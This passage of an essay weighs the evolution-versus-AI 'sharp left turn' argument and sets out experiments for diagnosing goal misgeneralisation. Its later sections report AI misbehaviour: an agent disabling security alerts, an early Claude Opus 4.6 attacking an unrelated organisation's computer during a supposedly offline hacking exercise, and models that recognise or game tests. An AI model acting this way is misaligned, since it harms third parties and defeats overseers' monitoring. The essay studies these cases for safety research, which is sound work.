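Selection also favours helping relatives, so it could in principle favour having no children if that led to enough extra nephews and nieces. By Hamilton's rule, a person who gives up two children would have to help full siblings have more than four extra children. Hardly anyone can do that in a country where women average fewer than two children each.

A genetic barrier is also an unlikely explanation, because fertility varies genetically and can respond to selection. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) reports that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% of the variation in age at first birth among 6,758 British and Dutch women. Women with a genetic tendency to start earlier also tended to have more children. *Evidence for evolution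 in response to natural selection in a contemporary human population* (Milot et al., 2011) reports a response to such selection on a small island in Quebec before industrialisation. Over 140 years, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and most of the change appeared to be genetic.

But selection is slow compared with social change. Suppose people average two children, with a variance of two, and a tenth of that variance is additive. Fisher's theorem then gives a rise of 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 children per generation if nothing else changes. According to the United Nations, the world average fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to about 2.3 in 2024. That fall took little more than a generation and was about ten times the rise that selection would produce in this example. Tropf and colleagues also noticed in their data that European women were having their first child later,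 although selection favoured having it earlier.

Limits on what people can think and know explain their drives better than they explain today's small families. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of the comparison between evolution and AI, argues that genes could not reliably make an adult want anything so abstract in every environment. A mind with such limits can leave more descendants by following appetites than by aiming to leave descendants, much as the simulated birds ate more when rewarded for exploring. But ignorance is not what keeps families small now, since people who understand inclusive fitness don't usually try to maximise it.

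The environment has changed as well. Cosmides and Tooby noted in 1987 that our species spent over 99% of its history as hunter-gatherers, and that biologists should expect some maladaptive behaviour in unprecedented situations. In 1992 they wrote that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". For example, a person who enjoys sex while using contraception is executing an adaptation, but the contraception prevents its usual result, reproduction.

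### Contraception is only part of the change

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the writer Kaj Sotala (2023) objects that people limited their families long before modern contraception, citing anthropological accounts of infanticide. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children. In one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom young children are a burden, generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala suggests that people have always weighed having children against other things, and that modern conditions have changed what they decide but not how they decide it.

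People want children for their own sake and want to look after them, which is a good reason not to treat the desire for sex as the only thing that used to produce children. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, so the other 78% had or wanted them.

However, limiting births can raise reproductive success when food is scarce. If a forager has six children and 30% survive, 1.8 reach adulthood; if she raises four and 60% survive, 2.4 do. Some of the infanticide that Sotala describes may therefore have been close to optimal for the individual. The Swedish results suggest that small families in rich countries don't have this benefit. The same way of weighing children against other things can be nearly optimal in one setting and far from optimal in another.

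The shortfall is therefore most likely due both to a changed environment and to drives that never aimed at descendants as such. Selection may yet favour people with a stronger wish for children, but reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations.

### The argument about AI

Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that selecting apes for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF". Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, Soares wrote, they invented condoms instead of adopting fitness as a goal.

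Soares expects something similar from AI. Developers might train a system until it seems to want what they want, but he expects its abilities to eventually improve enough to work far outside the situations it was trained in, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". Its good behaviour would then fail, because it depended on the old situations. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Alignment here means that a system pursues what its developers intend.

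They expect abilities to carry over better than goals because mistaken beliefs get corrected when plans based on them fail. A system that misunderstands physics will build rockets that explode, whatever the rockets are for. But if it skilfully pursues the wrong goal, its plans will succeed, and their success won't correct the goal.

In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point that most people still want children. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually want it if it were safe and cheap. They conclude that we like having children and families, but are "not people who like propagating our DNA". They fear that AI systems will care about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness, and will invent the equivalent of birth control for friendliness.

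The modest version of this argument is that a selection process can produce a mind whose goals differ from what the process rewarded. The human case establishes this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it. The dispute is over the stronger claim that AI systems are likely to depart so far from their training that the result is catastrophic.

### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Sotala's main objection is that selection favours particular traits, not fitness itself. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours those traits. *Concepts of fitness and selection (2013)* defends the same reading of four standard definitions of fitness.

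Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of an allele for pale wings, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder chooses the moths that look pale enough, which are all of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the number of pale alleles goes from 120 to 5,400 and the number of dark ones from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new numbers by the old gives a fitness of 45 for the pale allele and 32.5 for the dark one. The breeder was selecting for pale wings, and it would be odd to call this selecting for fitness.

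Natural selection can also change which trait it favours. Pale peppered moths did best in clean English woods, dark ones when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones again when the air cleared. Some bacteria gain from making a toxin and its antidote while their rivals are vulnerable. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote, until both become useful again. AI developers, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training. Sotala therefore thinks that training an AI to care about people resembles selecting humans to care about their children, which most humans still do.

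A commenter on Sotala's post gave the best answer to this. The breeder chose a colour first, and that choice made the pale moths fit. In the woods, colour mattered only because it affected whether moths survived and reproduced. The favoured colour reversed, but selection still favoured moths that left more descendants. The commenter added that the tactics rewarded in training can change too. A program learning Go by playing against copies of itself may benefit from a trick until the copies learn to counter it, but the aim is still to win.

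Sotala replied that Go training keeps pushing a program towards one goal, while selection gave people a mixture of motives, some only distantly related to reproduction. But Sotala accepted the modest version of the argument, that a behaviour can persist after its consequences have changed, and disputed only that human behaviour has become unrecognisable. The remaining disagreement is about how much human behaviour has changed, and it does not depend on whether we call fitness a target.

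Biologists have also not fully settled in what sense, if any, selection cumulatively improves the design of organisms. *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* (Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues) describes this as a long-standing problem.

### What in AI training corresponds to natural selection?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that Soares and Yudkowsky compare the wrong things. Selection changes genes, which influence how a brain grows, what it finds rewarding and how it learns. The brain then learns its particular values during one lifetime. Even at two updates a second, the brain would make more than a billion updates in 20 years, while selection acts once per generation. Gradient descent has no such gap because it adjusts the model's own weights throughout training.

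Modern people learn from the start in modern conditions, with roughly the same inherited learning rules as ancient people. On Pope's view, our behaviour shows what happens when the same learner grows up with different experience, rather than what an already trained model will do when its surroundings change.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews this debate and prefers to compare the genome to the code that developers write. The two comparisons match up the parts differently:

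| In AI development | Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Natural selection | Learning during one lifetime |
| The trained model | The human mind that selection produced | An adult's habits of thought and action |
| The training code and reward | No direct equivalent | The genome |

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers, who choose a model's data and rewards, to breeders, who choose which dogs to keep and where they live. Most modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The essay concedes that this is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace humanity with better owners.

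Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, but they draw the opposite lesson. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, they note that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Genes had no room for a full guide to when lying is safe, so making people who really cared about honesty was a compact way to make people who seemed honest. Gradient descent can store far more patterns of conversation, so it needs that shortcut less. This is a plausible reason not to expect human kindness from training, but it also weakens the original comparison. If the differences between the processes matter this much, we cannot use the human record to predict how far a trained model's goals will depart from the intended ones.

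Byrnes tries to keep the warning without relying on selection by imagining a designer, Ev, who gave humans their drives and learning rules 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa and then left. She returns to find people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and pills to prevent pregnancy. She would be surprised even though the drives still work, because people have invented options that did not exist in her tests. An AI that can make discoveries could likewise change its own circumstances in ways its developers never tested.

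This version answers much of Pope's objection because it compares Ev with people who design a learner. But Byrnes recognises that the comparison is limited, because Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch, test and retrain their systems. So the story is most relevant to an AI that keeps learning and acting with little supervision.

### Does a large population count as success?

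Others reply that humans are a success of selection by the only measure that matters. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. Cannell argues that if intelligence regularly turned animals away from reproduction, we should find ruins left by intelligent species that died out. Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, argues more broadly that selection favours whatever continues to exist. Humanity might do extremely well by that standard if it spreads to other galaxies.

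*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that stronger reproductive drives might have left fewer people alive today. Drives that led people to build communities and study their surroundings helped produce industry, which supported a much larger population. One commenter doubted that anyone could measure this, and the claim seems hard to test.

Critics of Cannell and Grace reply that selection favours alleles that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's size. A type can spread even when this leaves everyone with fewer offspring, as hawks can in the hawk-dove game. Cannell answers that groups and species also multiply or die out, which is true, but most adaptation comes from competition within populations.

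The critics have the better argument here. A population of eight billion is weak evidence of whether each person chooses what would leave the most descendants. But Cannell's measure may be closer to what matters for AI. Developers want a good result for people, and would not mind if a model fell short of its highest possible training score in some harmless way. If the departure were as mild as humanity's has been so far, they might be satisfied.

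### What evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement is about how to extend a definition to new cases. In the past, selection on human genes was also selection on DNA and on the traits it carried, so we cannot tell from the record which was the "real" objective. Yudkowsky and Soares would count children without DNA as a loss for selection, while *The Evolution Argument Sucks* would count them as a success if they inherited their parents' traits. Byrnes thinks the question has no right answer, and more data on human reproduction would not supply one. Developers face a practical form of the same problem, but they can say which outcome they intended.

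Experiments could show which part of training best corresponds to selection. Researchers could use an outer process to choose only the rewards and learning rule of one system, and use gradient descent to train a second system's weights directly on the same objective. They could then give both systems new options and compare how far each departs from the objective. If Pope's argument is right, the first system should depart much further. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* includes a comment that supports framing the question this way, since a cause shared by evolution and AI development can have different effects in each.

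We cannot estimate from the human case how often such departures happen, because it is a single example (Soares calls it "the one real example of intelligence being developed") and only a species that had survived could be here to discuss it. Birth records and genetic data over the next few generations could show whether selection strengthens the desire for children, but they would still cover only one species.

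Trained models are a better source of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers too little evidence for its conclusion. The CoinRun agents show that gradient descent can instil the wrong goal even when it adjusts every weight directly, so the evidence for this possibility no longer depends on an analogy with evolution. Varying the coin's position in training reduced the problem. Researchers can test whether such a correction still works on models that can invent options their developers never thought of, starting with weak models under close supervision.

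## Find out which cause is at work and what would correct it

Two explanations can fit the same shortfall but predict different experimental results. Gannets lay one egg although they can rear two chicks, and Lack's explanation was that food used to be scarcer. Rearing two chicks may instead wear the parents out so that they raise fewer young later, in which case one egg is still the best choice today. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add an egg to some nests and count all the young that the parents raise over their lives. Parents given an extra egg should raise more young than other parents if Lack was right, and fewer if the extra chick reduces their later breeding enough.

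The other causes call for the same approach: change the suspected cause, leave everything else alone and see whether the gap closes.

### Choose the yardstick first

Researchers need to write down what counts as the individual, how success is measured and which options are feasible before they see the results. If they choose the measure afterwards, they can call the same behaviour a success or a failure. In the model of copies that share a risk, for example, a copy that chooses A 80% of the time succeeds less often than it could, but its lineage grows as fast as possible.

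The more measures a researcher tries, the more likely it is that a behaviour that is not optimal will look optimal on at least one. Suppose such a behaviour has a 10% chance of looking optimal on any one measure. If the researcher tries five independent measures and reports the best match, the chance of a false success is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

With the yardstick fixed, each cause has its own test:

| Possible cause | Observation that singles it out | Experiment | Remedy |
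|---|---|---|---|
| The outer process rewards relatives, a lineage or a team | The individual scores badly, but the larger unit does about as well as it can | Score whole lineages or teams, then give members separate risks or rewards and see whether their behaviour changes | Reward the individual's own success, if that is what matters |
| Genetic barrier | The best type exists, but many of its offspring lack the trait | Remove the genetic constraint, for instance with a duplicated gene, and see whether the trait spreads | An allele or duplication that breeds true |
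| Chance in a small population | Small populations drift to different, worse traits, and large ones do not | Evolve populations of several sizes in the same conditions | Enlarge the population |
| Architecture | Networks of this type level off at the same score, whatever the training method | Enlarge the network, or let it write intermediate results | A larger or different architecture, or a chain of thought |
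| Search | Other weights in the same architecture fit the training data better | Restart from other weights, or train the network to copy a better policy | A better training method |
| Too little data | The network does much worse on fresh cases of the same kind | Add more cases of that kind | More data |
| Changed environment | Behaviour is good in the old conditions and poor in the new ones | Restore the old environment | Select or train in the new conditions, or make the old cue reliable again |
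| A goal that matched only in training | In new conditions, the system skilfully achieves something else | Create situations in which the two goals require different actions | Train on such situations |
| An inner reward that has outlived its use | Better memory or planning lowers the outer score | Change the inner reward and compare outer scores before and after the upgrade | Choose the inner reward again |
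| A learned optimiser with its own objective | Changing the internal objective alters plans in many tasks, as predicted | Edit the network's internal activity and test the predictions in new tasks | Retrain, then repeat the internal test as well as the behavioural ones |

A remedy can work without revealing the cause. The simulated bird ate far more worms when designers changed its reward, but its underlying problem was a lack of memory. Giving it a memory would have tested this more directly.

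Causes can also interact. A larger network may perform no better without more data, and more data may not help a small network. If neither change helps alone, developers should try both together before ruling either out.

### Measure the costs of a trait

Measuring the costs and benefits of a social trait can rule out some explanations for its spread. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) uses Hamilton's rule to sort these explanations. If a trait spreads even though it reduces its bearer's lifetime number of offspring, either related animals gain enough to outweigh the cost, or the trait spreads partly through something other than fitness differences between organisms, such as drift, mutation, migration or meiotic drive. If measurements show that relatedness times benefit (*rb*) is less than the cost (*c*), help to relatives can't explain the trait's spread by itself.

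These measurements should come from experiments where possible. Birch discusses an imaginary "hanger-on" trait that makes animals seek out successful companions. A survey would find that animals with hangers-on have more offspring, as if the hangers-on had helped them. Removing some of the hangers-on would show that they make no difference.

### Orzack and Sober's test

In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober present a test for claims that a trait is optimal. They separate three claims of increasing strength: selection played some role in the trait's evolution; selection was an important cause; and selection is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is the best of the locally available alternatives. Heterozygote advantage can satisfy the second claim but not the third, because selection strongly affects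 the population but the best type, the heterozygote, does not breed true.

Their test of the strongest claim has two parts:

1. A model in which selection is the only evolutionary force must predict the trait's measured value, within sampling error.
2. Individuals must fit the prediction equally well when researchers measure each of them repeatedly.

Many studies check only whether a trait changes in the predicted direction, which leaves room for opinion. Orzack and Sober describe how biologists disagreed about one set of sex-ratio data published in 1980. According to one book, the data met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". A numerical criterion chosen in advance would have prevented this disagreement.

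The second part is necessary because an average can hide individual failures. If a model predicts that each bird will lay eight eggs, but half lay six and half lay ten, the average matches the prediction even though no bird does.

But the second part is stricter than the best-response standard. In the hawk-dove game, a population can reach its equilibrium with lifelong hawks and lifelong doves in equal numbers, or with animals that each play hawk half the time. Orzack and Sober would accept only the second population as evidence of individual optimality. Yet a lifelong hawk in the first population does as well as a dove and could not gain by switching. Differences between individuals are therefore a reason to look for a genetic barrier, but they don't show on their own that any individual could do better.

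### Digger wasps and parasitic wasps

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. One was Brockmann, Dawkins and Grafen's 1979 work on digger wasps. A female can dig a burrow or enter one dug by another female, and she typically makes about 12 such decisions in her six-week life. The researchers modelled the best mix of digging and entering.

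In a New Hampshire population, the model's predictions closely matched what the wasps did. Orzack and Sober calculated a chi-square statistic of 0.608 with one degree of freedom. If the model were correct, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 44% of the time. Individual females also did not differ significantly in their mix of the two behaviours, so the population passed both parts of the test. The model failed in a Michigan population.

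The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks, because 12 decisions are too few to estimate one wasp's rate of entering precisely. If a female's true rate is 40%, the rate observed over 12 decisions will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, so two females with quite different habits could easily look alike. Orzack and Sober point out that, in general, having too few measurements favours a verdict of optimality.

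The other set of studies tested *Nasonia vitripennis*, the parasitic wasp whose best sex ratio depends on how many females lay in the same place. Orzack and other colleagues bred 12 strains, each from a single wild female, and measured several females from each. Perfect agreement between the observed and optimal ratios would have given a rank correlation of 1. The researchers required only that the 95% confidence interval include 0.95, and none of the 12 strains met this standard. Most strains did change their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but some fitted the model significantly better than others. Selection had evidently moved the trait towards the optimum, though not every strain had reached it.

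### Can extra constraints always rescue a model?

A biologist whose model fails can add a constraint, such as the animal's poor eyesight or shortage of time, and still call the trait optimal. If biologists can always do this, no result can count against optimality.

Orzack and Sober accept a revised model only if there is independent evidence for the new constraint and individuals then fit the revised prediction equally well. They add that explanations that don't assume optimality are just as easy to invent, so this objection applies to both kinds of explanation.

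In *Nasonia*, for example, there is separate evidence that females do not register each other when they judge the competition. This limit could explain why all strains miss the optimum in the same way, but not why some miss it by more than others, unless the strains also differ in what they can detect. Orzack and Sober think that genetics probably prevented some strains from reaching the optimum, but they call this unproven.

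Their reply is convincing as long as researchers test each added constraint, which a further experiment can refute. Researchers should also test the revised model on a population they did not use to revise it. The failure in Michigan shows why success with one population is not enough.

### A worked audit of a network

In machine learning, developers can often run the necessary experiments themselves. Suppose they train a network to steer a delivery robot through a warehouse, with ample training data, and score it by the share of parcels it delivers correctly. As a reference, they use a slow planning program that has a complete map. The numbers are illustrative:

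| System | Conditions | Score | Gap from the row above | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Training | 0.95 | – | – |
| Best network of this type | Training | 0.90 | 0.05 | Architecture |
| Trained network | Training | 0.88 | 0.02 | Search |
| Trained network | New | 0.50 | 0.38 | Changed environment |

To estimate the best score a given type of network can reach, the developers might train 50 networks from different starting weights, train others to copy the reference policy, and take the highest score. A better network may still exist, so the architecture accounts for at most 0.05 of the shortfall from the reference policy, and search accounts for at least 0.02.

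Small gaps may also be noise. If each score comes from 1,000 deliveries, the difference between two scores near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.014, so a gap of 0.02 could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 deliveries each, the standard error falls to about 0.004.

The developers should then run the reference policy in the new warehouse. If it still scores 0.95, the full 0.38 needs explaining. If it scores only 0.80, the new warehouse is probably harder for any system, and about 0.23 is left to explain. They should also train a network of the same type in the new warehouse. If that network does well, the architecture can handle the new conditions.

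In this example, a larger network or a longer training run would be a poor first fix, because the environment accounts for most of the loss.

### Lost ability or a different target?

The robot may score 0.50 because it gets lost in the new warehouse, or because it is competently taking parcels to the wrong place. Suppose every training parcel went to a bay beside a blue door. In the new warehouse, half the parcels still go to the bay beside the blue door and the other half go elsewhere. The developers can score the two halves separately:

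| Explanation | Correct deliveries when the parcel belongs at the blue door | Correct deliveries when it belongs elsewhere | Deliveries to the blue door when it belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different target | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Lost ability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Both robots deliver half the parcels correctly overall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used this kind of check to support its diagnosis. Its agents did well on levels where the true and substitute goals agreed, and scored highly on the substitute goal where the two differed.

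A single well-chosen case can suggest which cause is at work. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test of the language model Gopher, which had learned to ask for missing values before working out an expression. When no values were missing, it asked a redundant question anyway. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question. When something is missing, that rule gives the same result as asking for what is needed.

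Both explanations can be true at once. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. An agent that wrongly believes it can reach an impossible target chooses and plans badly, so correcting that belief reduces both kinds of failure.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) divides failures more finely for agents that carry out long tasks. An agent can set itself the wrong target, miss information about its surroundings, focus on a local obstacle instead of the original goal, or fail to check its work. Each of these failures can happen in any subtask, so developers need to find the step at which the run first went wrong.

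OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case that fits the first category. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too. Someone who saw only the disabled alerts might have suspected an attempt to escape monitoring.

Anthropic faced a similar question about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which attacked another organisation's computer in January 2026 during a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the target might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic questioned it later, it described the computer as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine included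 in the exercise the other 21%.

These answers suggest a mistaken belief more than a wish to do harm. But a model's later account of its actions may not describe what caused them. A better test would be to rerun the exercise in a sealed copy of the environment, with a clear notice that the computer belongs to someone else. If the model still carried on, the mistaken belief could not be the whole explanation.

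### What behaviour cannot settle

Such tests can separate only the goals their designers think of. If the robot was heading for the brightest light, and the blue door had a lamp over it, the table above would point to the wrong substitute. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a harder case, in which people train a model on labels that are always correct. The model may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

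The paper also discusses a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs well across many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. The proof takes the agent's goal as given, so such performance is evidence about what the agent knows but doesn't show what it is trying to achieve.

Treating one optimal-looking trait as proof of a goal is a related mistake. The digger wasps mix digging and entering almost exactly as predicted, but they fight over a burrow without assessing its contents. Suppose a behaviour looks optimal in 90% of systems that have a goal and in 50% of those that do not. If we gave the goal a 10% probability beforehand, seeing the behaviour once should raise it only to 17%. Five independent behaviours of this kind would raise it to 68%. Independence is hard to achieve, because behaviours shaped in the same training conditions may all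 follow the same substitute for the goal.

### What interpretability adds

Examining a system's workings can reveal a substitute that nobody thought to test for. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. Reading the tree was enough to detect goal misgeneralisation, without specially designed test levels. If none of the tree's questions is about where the goal is, for example, the agent cannot follow the goal to a new place. A later tree solved levels with random layouts and was still readable.

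Large language models have no such readable policy. Researchers have to infer what a model's internal activity means and then change it to see whether behaviour changes as expected, as they did with the planning networks in Sokoban. Even a successful intervention shows only that the activity affects behaviour in the situations tested. In an audit, such interventions are mainly useful for suggesting new situations to test.

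### How reliable are current methods?

OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and automated auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Fixed tests are easy to repeat, but a model may recognise them. Models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they knew they were in a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

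Monitoring avoids some of this artificiality but can miss rare failures. If a model fails once in a million tasks, developers must observe about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, even with a monitor that never misses. Real monitors and searches miss some failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the one in January, but overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, one of which contained the January attack. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

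Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence to reach an overall judgment. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

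METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They began before Anthropic announced more access for independent evaluators and did not have that access. Reviewers working this way can check whether the reported evidence supports the conclusions, but they can do little to show whether the company's tests and monitoring missed something.

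Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication review. Even a sound verdict on current models may not apply to later ones. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, evidence about it is less reassuring about a more capable successor, even one that behaves just as well in tests. OpenAI also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.
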